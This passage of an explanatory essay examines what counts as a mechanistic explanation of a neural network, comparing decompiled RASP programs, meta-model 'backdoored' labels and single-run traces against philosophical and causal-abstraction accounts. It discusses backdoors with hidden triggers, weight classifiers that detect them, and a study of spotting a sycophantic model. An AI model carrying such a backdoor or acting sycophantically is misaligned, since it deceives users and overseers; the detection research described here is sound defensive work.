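# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network, and whether a program or a classifier's output qualifies

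## Networks, programs and the kinds of output called explanations

An artificial neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Developers choose the layout of these operations (the architecture), the training data and the training procedure, which adjusts the constants in the arithmetic until the outputs are good. Developers do not write the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, and in almost every case nobody knows what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to discover that method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

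That definition is broad and doesn't specify what an investigator should produce. Some researchers want a program that specifies what the network computes. Others accept a verdict such as "contains a backdoor", an English answer from a second network trained to interpret the first, or a record of the steps that led to one particular output. All of these are called explanations or interpretations.

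### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A network's weights are constants, fixed once training ends and the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results of its arithmetic, and the network computes new ones for each input. A true statement about the weights is therefore relevant to everything the network could do, while a list of activations records only a single run.

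Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single letters) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) follows the common view of these vectors as a residual stream, a kind of memory that each layer reads from and adds to. The layers alternate between two types.

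An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. If $x$ is the stack of vectors, one row per position, a head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T})$$

and adds $A\,x\,W_{OV}$ to the stream. The matrix $W_{QK}$ yields a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Those proportions, the attention pattern, fix how much each position takes from each other position. $W_{OV}$ fixes what it takes and where in the vector the result goes. The other type of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Roughly, heads fetch and MLPs calculate.

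A neural network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on every possible input, so anyone who has them can recompute every activation exactly. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) starts from this fact and asks why interpretation should take so much work.

### Why having the weights is not enough

The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* attributes the difficulty to the number of connections, because simple components produce complex behaviour when they interact. A network's visible parts also don't correspond to separate functions. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several different kinds of thing. In addition, different sets of weights can compute the same function. Atkinson points out that neurons can swap places without changing the network's behaviour if their weights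 move with them, so a layer of 32 neurons has about $10^{35}$ equivalent orderings. Finally, the network may use a method that no person would have guessed. A small transformer trained on modular addition (add two numbers, keep the remainder) used a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as waves, which researchers recognised only in retrospect.

Recent experiments test how much a language model can learn about a network by reading its weights. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could read the printed weights of a small game-playing network and name the game. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this and then trained networks on other games, whose weights Astra could not have seen before. From the network for Whac-A-Mole it recovered the nine holes and named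 the game in all three runs. But it wrongly said that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Even naming the game correctly is weaker evidence than it seems because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, the prompt in the MIT game experiment labels what each input channel represents and the first-layer weights map directly onto the squares of the board.

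Watching a network run can reveal what reading its weights did not. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts in the MIT study to identify, from weights alone, which of two small language models was sycophantic. It succeeded on all three pairs once it could read attention patterns on its own prompts. These samples are tiny, but everything in the attention patterns followed from weights Astra already had.

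The situation is different when someone has set the weights according to a plan. Astra can also write a network for the game Breakout weight by weight, and only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate this network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in every game state tested. Researchers have for some years used networks that implement a known program, most of which start as programs written in a language called RASP.

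### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, designed so that its programs can move information only in the ways a transformer can. Every variable is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from 0.

Elementwise operations change each position independently of the others, as an MLP layer does. On the input "hi", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2]. The `select` operation compares pairs of positions and returns a grid of true and false values, which corresponds to an attention pattern. The `aggregate` operation then averages the values that the grid selects for each position. If the grid selects the first value for position 0, the first two for position 1 and all three for position 2, aggregating [10, 20, 30]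 gives [10, 15, 20]. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` performs the function of one attention head.

Three lines are enough for a useful program. This one, adapted from an example that Weiss and colleagues give, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
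```

On "xacx" the variable `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1], and the result is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns such a program into the weights of a working transformer. It first converts the program to a graph of operations and determines which values each variable can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention block, using a hand-made library of blocks. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the matrices. For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. One MLP layer and one attention head do all the computation. Two other layers do nothing but are included because attention and MLP layers must alternate.

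Compiling a known program into a network lets researchers check an interpretation of the network against the right answer, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. But compiled networks are less realistic, because their weights are sparse and tidy, unlike trained weights. RASP itself has no loops whose length depends on the input, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

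### Backdoors, meta-models and interventions

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical case, in which an attacker implants the behaviour and can then choose an input that makes the network misclassify an image. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers do not know the trigger. The weights must contain the backdoor somehow, so backdoors are an obvious target for anyone who reads weights. However, the essay *What progress have we made on automated auditing* cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for some classes of model, detection is impossible even with full access to the model.

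A meta-model is a network that takes another network as its input. Langosco and colleagues use the weights as input, as does *Weight Oracles* (2026), which studies one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. The meta-model in *Meta-Models* (2024) takes a language model's activations instead. A meta-model that takes weights and outputs a label such as "backdoored" is a weight classifier. Training any of these meta-models requires many networks for which the right output is already available.

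In a causal intervention, an investigator changes one internal quantity while the network runs, leaves the network's other components alone and observes the output. This distinguishes quantities the network uses from those that only accompany the behaviour. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, setting `is_x` to 0 at the last position of "xacx" should lower the last output from 1/2 to 1/4. If the output did not change, the network would be computing it from something other than that value.

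### One network, three deliverables

Suppose a small transformer reads strings of five letters, each "a" or "b", and returns the more frequent letter, except that it always returns "b" if the string opens with "bb". Given "bbaaa", it returns "b", although "a" is more frequent.

The exception changes the answer on only one of the 32 possible strings, "bbaaa", because every other string that opens with "bb" already has at least three b's. A tester who tried ten different strings at random would have a 31 per cent chance of including that one, and would otherwise conclude that the network simply counts b's. Real networks accept far more than 32 inputs.

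One investigator delivers a program, here in RASP, with the answer taken from the last position:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
frac_a     = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
first      = aggregate(select(indices, 0, ==), tokens)
second     = aggregate(select(indices, 1, ==), tokens)
opens_bb   = first == "b" and second == "b"
answer     = "b" if opens_bb or frac_a < 0.5 else "a"
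```

The program describes how the network gets from a string to a letter for all 32 strings, so it is a candidate for a whole-model explanation. Someone who had never used the network could predict all of its outputs from the program.

Another investigator gives a one-word answer, "backdoored", to the question "Does the network contain hidden behaviour?" Like the program, this answer concerns the whole network, but it doesn't let us predict the output for any string, and it doesn't identify the trigger or its effect. Whether it is correct also depends on what the designer intended, which the weights don't determine. If the designer had wanted strings starting with "bb" to give "b", the same network with the same program would contain no backdoor.

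The last kind of explanation is a trace of what the network did on "bbaaa". One head averaged over all five positions and wrote 0.6, the share of a's. Two more heads fetched the first two letters, both "b". An MLP layer turned that pair into a flag, which overrode the 0.6, so the network returned "b". When the flag is set to zero by hand, the same run returns "a". This trace is an input-specific explanation. It explains why the network returned "b" on this input but doesn't explain its output on "abbab".

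Sharkey and colleagues find the same divide in the field's history. They write that one line of work grew out of asking why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems.

The program looks like the richest of the three, but it alone risks describing a computation the network doesn't run. A rival program could drop `opens_bb` and compare the whole string with "bbaaa". The two programs are functionally equivalent, since they agree on all 32 strings, so testing outputs can't show which one the network runs. An intervention could show this by recording the flag's value while the network reads "bbabb" and substituting it for the flag's value while the network reads "abaaa". The output becomes "b" if the flag stands for "opens with bb" and stays "a" if it stands for "is exactly bbaaa".

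### The same technique, two outputs

In 2023 Langosco and colleagues trained a meta-model on the weights of about 4,000 small image classifiers to distinguish clean ones from backdoored ones. It was more than 99 per cent accurate when the test triggers were of the same kind as those in training. Atkinson credits Langosco and colleagues with a second use of meta-models that year, generating RASP code from the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers, and distinguishes both uses from other weight-reading research, which had mostly predicted training settings and test performance. Baker, a co-author of the backdoor paper, describes the code generation in detail in *Inverse Tracr* (2023), a Cambridge master's thesis that Langosco co-supervised.

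Both methods follow the same outline. Researchers create thousands of networks whose correct descriptions are known from how they were built, train a meta-model on pairs of weights and descriptions, and test it on networks it has not seen. The description is a program in one method and a yes or no in the other.

Baker holds that decompiling a transformer into its program is the ultimate way of understanding it, because a program is exact and people are used to reading programs. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, which describes a similar decompiler trained independently, is less sure that the result would be readable. It compares going from weights to RASP with going from binary to assembly code, which is progress, though a billion lines of assembly would still not reveal a system's goals. The Cambridge thesis *Pre-training meta-models for interpretability* treats predicting a network's properties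 as an easier task that can gauge what meta-models might later do for interpretability. The essay *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* calls the approach "non-mechanistic", though it is entirely in favour of it.

Explanations can be classified by how the investigator obtained them or by what they contain. The recovered program and the backdoor label have the same kind of origin, since both are outputs of a trained network whose own workings nobody has explained. They differ in content, because only the program names parts and steps. The definition from Sharkey and colleagues leaves open whether the label qualifies as a mechanistic explanation. It requires that a practical goal be reached through knowledge of the network's mechanisms. A person who has only the label "backdoored" can reach a practical goal, such as refusing to deploy the network, but it is disputed whether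 the label amounts to any knowledge of mechanisms.

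## Conceptual arguments about what "mechanistic" means

Whether the label "backdoored" counts as knowledge of a mechanism depends on what a mechanism is, and researchers disagree about that. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues write that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They add that many researchers rely on three working assumptions instead: activations hold the values of the variables in a computation, successive layers combine those values in structured circuits, and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

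These assumptions describe the kind of network researchers hope to find. To decide whether a particular program, label or trace describes such a network in the right way, we also need the verbal definitions researchers and philosophers have proposed.

### Reverse engineering, and four senses of one word

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in a series of essays that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. Other researchers were growing sceptical of these methods at the time. A saliency map connects an input to an output without describing what happens in between.

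Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) adopt the comparison in their survey, *Unboxing the Black Box*. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions that people can't read, and a reverse engineer works back to something readable. Elhage and colleagues gave the field its first explicit definition in 2021, describing it as an attempt to recover the detailed computations of a transformer much as a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

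On this view, the ideal output is a program. But a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had human-written source code, which weakens the comparison, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the network's computation has a short, readable version. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the definition also leaves open which methods are acceptable, and they think this helps explain why "mechanistic" has come to mean several different things.

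They distinguish four senses. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms, at the level of a network's intermediate representations, that explain at least part of how an input becomes an output. Their example is the induction head, a type of attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence. Given "ABABA", some heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it, so the model can predict "B". This sense excludes experiments on inputs and outputs alone, and studies that only correlate activations with inputs.

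Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head explanation doesn't meet it, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern or how attending to the earlier "B" leads the model to predict another. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter definition would exclude most early work in the field and isn't yet widely used.

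Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense of "mechanistic" covers any research that describes a network's internals or, in their other wording, any inspection of them. A weight classifier fits only the second wording, because it inspects every weight but its output, "backdoored", describes the network's behaviour rather than its internals.

The other two senses are cultural. "Mechanistic" can mean any work by members of a community that grew up around AI safety, or any research on interpreting AI models. Neither sense distinguishes a program from a label. Baker worked on both the RASP decompiler and the backdoor detector, so their outputs would have the same status under a definition based on authorship alone.

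### Parts, activities and interventions

Philosophers of science had an account of mechanisms two decades before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". They developed it for sciences such as biology and neuroscience, and Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential version in 2000. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they jointly produce the phenomenon. An explanation is not mechanistic if it only places the phenomenon under a general law or describes it again in other words.

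Millière and Buckner call the last of these the Re-description Fallacy. Their examples are describing a language model as "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication". In their view, even a complete mathematical description of the network as one enormous function would be useless for explaining the network's behaviour in a specific context.

The program for the five-letter network comes close to merely redescribing the network's behavior. Its last line nearly translates the sentence "it returns 'b' if the string opens with 'bb', and otherwise the more frequent letter". Anyone could write that sentence after testing all 32 strings, without looking inside the network. The program is more than a redescription because it comes with the additional claim that `frac_a` and `opens_bb` stand for quantities that exist inside the network and affect its output.

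A claim like that needs a definition of cause, and Millière and Buckner take theirs from the philosopher James Woodward. On his interventionist view, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. For example, setting the flag that marks strings opening with "bb" to zero changes nothing on "bbabb", because four of the five letters are b's and the network returns "b" anyway. On "bbaaa", the same intervention changes the answer to "a". One such change is enough to make the flag a cause of the output, so an investigator who tried only "bbabb" would wrongly conclude that it wasn't.

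Woodward's definition also shows why finding information inside a network isn't enough to explain it mechanistically. Researchers often look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and identifying the word they spell from the ripples. A good enough device might do this, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

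The five-letter network contains a similar case. Adding the flag to the share of a's gives 1.6 for "bbaaa" and at most 1.4 for every other string, so a very simple probe could detect "bbaaa" perfectly. But the network only checks the first two letters and counts the a's, without ever checking for "bbaaa" itself.

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name Rabiza as another author who connects the field with philosophy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues accept Kästner and Crook's argument and develop it in two directions.

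A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so researchers have to identify the phenomenon before they can explain it. This makes the study of outputs part of the search for mechanisms, although interpretability researchers often contrast the two. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, since these limit what the mechanism could be. In the five-letter network, an investigator who hadn't noticed the odd answer to "bbaaa" would have little reason to look for a flag.

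Williams and colleagues also argue that a network need not have one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a simple part at one level is a whole mechanism at the level below. They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. So the program with `opens_bb` could be a mechanistic explanation, and so could a finer account of how individual neurons in the MLP layer compute that flag.

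### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn ideas like these into a test. An explanation of a neural network is a valid mechanistic one if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the neural network itself and leaves out the larger software system around it, which may include tools, a procedure for choosing words, or several models working together. Reading the reasoning a language model writes before its answer is a system-level method, so by this condition it isn't mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the condition reflects how the field happened to develop, and that one could imagine looking for causal mechanisms in whole systems.

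An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist, not idealisations that only help people think or predict. Suppose someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives a causal sequence, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. In machine learning, Varma and colleagues used a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits to explain grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later begins to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard such an explanation as non-ontic.

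A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, without unexplained gaps. This condition does most of the excluding:

- It rules out statistical explanations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks.
- It rules out explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".
- It rules out explanations by general law, such as "the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated". To make this one causal-mechanistic, we would have to add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them.

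Finally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that a *falsifiable* explanation yields testable predictions. An explanation that would fit any experimental result fails this condition.

One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's everyday examples is "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten." This explanation is ontic, since tungsten is real, but it isn't causal-mechanistic, since it contains no steps. "The network returned 'b' because it has a backdoor" has the same form. It may be true and even useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that their definition implies no judgement of worth, and that methods outside it could be valuable in practice or supply material for mechanistic work.

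They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's own steps. Let $s_i$ be the activations the explanation predicts at layer $i$, and let $x_i$ be the network's actual activations there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of inputs $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ matches $x_i$ at every layer.

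The rival program for the five-letter network, which compares the whole string with "bbaaa", matches the network's output on all 32 strings but misdescribes how the network produces it. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, the two programs agree at the computational level (what the system computes) but differ at the algorithmic level (the steps it uses).

The definition compares activations, which are long vectors, but a RASP program yields values such as 0.6 and "b". To apply the definition to a program, somebody has to specify where in the residual stream each value sits. Tracr specifies this when it compiles a program, but a decompiler that outputs only the program leaves it out, so nobody can check explanatory faithfulness. The definition also doesn't set the size of $D$, so an explanation could be faithful over a billion inputs or over one.

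Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a unique ideal explanation for researchers to aim at, which they call the ur-explanation. They defend this by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's accurate new predictions would be miraculous if the theory were far from the truth. Similarly, it would be an odd coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activations at every layer but was badly wrong.

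That seems a fair reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately correct. It doesn't show that there is only one correct explanation, because a coarse account and a fine account of the same network can both predict successfully. Williams and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. But allowing several decompositions, as they do, doesn't make the rival program correct, because its causal claim is false at its own level of description.

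### Definitions by algorithm and by use

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. A program written from a table of 32 inputs and outputs doesn't translate the inner computation, even if it is perfectly correct, because its author never examined that computation. An algorithm is a general procedure, so the record of a single run is at most an example of one.

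The requirement that humans understand the result rests on an assumption that might be false, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the principle is that people could understand most of what is important for the behaviour of a system like a trained network, if they had the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the principle. It would be false if a network relied on "alien concepts" that no person could ever grasp. A decompiler might still produce an exact program for such a network, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition would exclude that program.

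The definition from Sharkey and colleagues instead depends on whether a person can use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. In their account of reverse engineering, researchers usually gain this knowledge by decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and then testing those hypotheses.

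The "or" in this definition covers both sides of a recent split in the field described by Simon and colleagues. The ambitious camp hopes for a full explanatory theory, and the pragmatic camp mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The trace of "bbaaa" is enough for a pragmatist who wants to remove the exception, because it identifies the flag, and holding the flag at zero makes the network a plain majority counter on every string.

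However, the definition doesn't say what "mechanisms" are, so it can't settle the hardest cases alone. The rival program predicts all 32 outputs, but whether a person who relies on it understands the network depends on whether the program counts as knowledge of mechanisms, which is again a question about parts and causes.

### Must a program's variables match the network's parts?

The argument that matters most for decompilation began in neuroscience, over whether mathematical models of the brain explain anything. David Kaplan and Carl Craver require the variables in an explanatory model to map onto parts of the mechanism, which is called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. Williams and colleagues cite them to distinguish mechanistic models from descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture a system's causal structure.

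The program with `opens_bb` meets this condition. Its variable `frac_a` maps onto the number that one head writes, `first` and `second` map onto the letters that two other heads fetch, and `opens_bb` maps onto the flag. The rival program fails because no part of the network represents "is exactly bbaaa". It is a descriptive model written as code. Reading the rival program wouldn't reveal this, because the same program would be the correct explanation of a different network with the same 32 outputs. So reading or running a decompiler's output can't establish that it is an explanation.

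Mazviita Chirimuuta replies that some computational explanations are good without being mechanistic. This reply has some merit. If somebody asks why the network returned "a" for "abaaa", we can reasonably answer from either program that most of the letters are a's, which is enough for many purposes.

One program implies that the network returned "b" for "bbaaa" because of the first two letters, and the other implies that it did so because of all five. The difference would matter if the network also accepted six-letter strings and handled them in the same way. It would then return "b" for "bbaaaa", as the correct program predicts, while the rival would predict "a". Chirimuuta's reply also doesn't broaden the meaning of "mechanistic". If she is right, a program that matches a network's behaviour but not its parts may be a good explanation, though not a mechanistic one.

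Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, loosen the mapping requirement without dropping it, and argue that some artificial neural networks can be mechanistic models of the brain. Under their criteria, 3M++, the modeller must first find a level of description that is abstract but still detailed enough to be "runnable", then map the model onto a brain by the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one individual's brain onto another's. No two brains match neuron for neuron, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match a brain that closely.

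For decompilation, the program takes the place of the model and the network takes the place of the brain. A RASP program can literally be run. The mapping between program and network may then be about as loose as the one between two networks trained in the same way. Such networks can have their neurons in different orders, so a program loses nothing by ignoring the order. A variable may also be spread across many neurons. Allowing this is sensible because single neurons in a trained network tend to respond to several different things, so requiring one neuron per variable would disqualify nearly every program.

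But a loose mapping can make the wrong program qualify again. If any quantity that can be calculated from the activations counts as the counterpart of a variable, then "is exactly bbaaa" has a counterpart too, namely whether the flag plus the share of a's exceeds 1.5. Interventions rule this program out, because it can't explain how the answer changes when an investigator copies the flag from a run on "bbabb" into a run on "abaaa". Causal abstraction, the formal theory of such mappings, therefore makes interventions part of the definition.

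### Verdicts on the program, the label and the trace

The following table applies each account to the three descriptions of the five-letter network, assuming the network has the parts named in the trace.

| Account | Program | Label "backdoored" | Trace of "bbaaa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (Olah; Elhage and colleagues) | Yes: readable source code for what the weights compute | No: recovers no computation | Partly: recovers one run of the computation |
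| Narrow technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Yes, once interventions confirm that its variables are causes | No: refers to nothing between input and output | Yes: setting the flag to zero changes the output |
| Broad technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Yes: describes internal quantities | Yes if inspecting the weights is enough, no if the result must describe them | Yes: describes activations |
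| Cultural senses (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Depends on who produced it, or yes for any interpretability research | Same as for the program | Same as for the program |
| Parts, activities and organisation (Machamer, Darden and Craver; Kästner and Crook; Williams and colleagues) | Yes: names parts and how they combine | No: names a kind of behaviour and no parts | Yes, for one event |
| Interventionism (Woodward) | Yes: predicts the effect of changing each variable | No: names nothing to intervene on | Yes: includes a successful intervention |
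| Four conditions (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Yes: meets all four | No: contains no causal chain | Yes, over a domain of one string, but leaves generalisation unexplained |
| Human-understandable algorithm (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Yes, if its author derived it from the inner computation | No: not an algorithm | No: a single run of an algorithm |
| Prediction or practical goals (Sharkey and colleagues) | Yes: predicts all 32 outputs | Disputed: supports a decision not to deploy, perhaps without any knowledge of mechanisms | Yes for removing the exception, no for predicting other outputs |
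| Mapping requirement (Kaplan and Craver) | Yes: each variable has a matching part | No: has no variables to map | Yes: refers to the parts directly |
| Non-mechanistic computational explanation (Chirimuuta) | Could explain even without matching parts | No: specifies no computation | Not at issue: already refers to parts |
| Runnable description, looser mapping (Cao and Yamins) | Yes: runs, and matches the parts closely enough | No: can't run | No: can't run on another string |

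Almost every "yes" in the program's column depends on the assumption that the parts exist. For the rival program, most of those answers become "no", and Chirimuuta's reply becomes its best defence.

Even a classifier that was right about every network would output only one word, with no parts, steps or variables in it, so greater accuracy would not bring the label closer to a mechanistic explanation. If the classifier instead returned "backdoored, with the trigger 'bb', which an MLP layer turns into a flag that overrides the letter count", its output would begin to meet the accounts of mechanistic explanation that the label alone fails, and it would also be much closer to being a program.

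The trace is a better explanation than one might expect, but only because an investigator has already interpreted it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every output of every network has a "straightforward explanation", the complete record of the arithmetic that led to it. This record amounts to a formal proof that the network outputs $y$ for input $x$, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

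The trace of "bbaaa" omits most of the arithmetic and names a few quantities, including a flag for strings that start with "bb". On "bbaaa" alone, the flag's value could equally mean "is exactly bbaaa", and the investigator would have to look at other strings to choose between the two readings. An explanation of one run can therefore contain general claims about the network, which need evidence from other inputs.

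### Grading explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* opens with two mechanistic explanations of the same model that both seemed valid. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) produced them by studying the same algorithmic task, but Wu and colleagues observed that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that in their view make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including the work of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch.

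Some virtues concern fit. The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability it gives to the data $x_T$ on which its author built it. Its fruitfulness is $P(x_I \mid E)$, the probability it gives to data $x_I$ that weren't available at the time. An explanation is "hard to vary" if it sits at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the fit by more than it costs in added complexity. This penalises explanations that their authors have patched to fit awkward results.

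Co-explanation is supposed to capture how well an explanation accounts for many observations together, beyond its success with each one separately:

$$\log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$$

A trace scores zero by this formula because, with one observation, the numerator and denominator are equal. That seems right, but the program for the five-letter network also scores zero, because it predicts each of the 32 outputs with certainty, which makes both quantities 1. Intuitively, the program unifies 32 facts, unlike the trace, and the formula doesn't capture this difference.

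Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to grade four methods as good, moderate or poor, based on their own judgement and a rubric. Clustering a network's inputs or activations gives falsifiable explanations but not causal-mechanistic ones. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features that are mostly inactive, do only moderately well as causal explanations. Circuit analysis is causal and falsifiable, but it does badly on unification because researchers seldom relate circuits to each other or to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that converts an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's performance and so tests the explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

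Simplicity is one of the three virtues they consider most important for choosing between valid explanations, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, but it is the most doubtful of the three. They describe three main ways to measure it: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They accept that these measures can rank explanations differently.

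The two programs for the five-letter network show how easily this happens. In Python, with the string stored as `s`, the wrong program's test is `s=="bbaaa"`, which has 10 characters, and the correct program's test is `s[:2]=="bb"`, which has 11. The wrong program's test is therefore simpler by length. If we instead count the letters each test depends on, the correct program's test is simpler, because it depends on two letters rather than five. But then we have to treat letters as the entities, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is often unclear what to count.

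A more basic objection is that a simpler explanation need not be more likely to be true. A short explanation is easier to remember and use, but that is no reason to think the network works that way. For example, the small transformer that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues note that a person might do such a sum with simple carries, and anyone who had preferred the simpler hypothesis that the transformer did the same would have been wrong.

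Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence of the virtues as signs of truth. A defender could also argue that we should measure simplicity by what is simple for a network, and that training favours networks that are simple in this sense. If so, simpler explanations of trained networks would be true more often. Nobody knows whether training has this effect in general, and Simon and colleagues list the question as an open problem. They report that researchers widely believe in some bias towards simple functions, but have characterised it precisely only in very specific settings, and that the right measure of complexity is unclear.

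Fruitfulness doesn't have this problem. If an explanation correctly predicts the result of an intervention that nobody had tried when its author proposed it, that is evidence about the network itself, however long the explanation is.

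## Formal tests of whether a network implements a program

Causal abstraction makes the philosophers' mapping requirement precise enough to test. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue that a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's arithmetic, rather than a "just-so" story, only if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

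### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

The theory treats the program and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The program's variables are quantities such as `frac_a`, and the network's are its activations.

An alignment map connects the program to the network by assigning each program variable $X$ its own group of neurons $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that translates their activations into a value of $X$. Some neurons may belong to no group. To compare the two on an input, we set the neurons in $\Pi_X$ to some activations $h$, let the network finish, and translate the result. We also set $X$ to $\pi_X(h)$ in the program and let the program finish. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two results always agree, for every input in the domain and every combination of variables we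 set.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that such a simplification consists of dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The program therefore contains less detail than the arithmetic, but everything it implies about interventions is true.

Activations are real numbers, so nobody can try every possible $h$, and most values would never occur in practice anyway. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test a program with interchange interventions, which insert only activations that the network produces on some real input. The investigator picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, runs the network on $s$, and records the activations at the location $L$ that supposedly holds $X$. The investigator then runs the network on $b$, overwrites the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones, and lets the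 run finish. The program $P$ undergoes the same swap, and the test is whether

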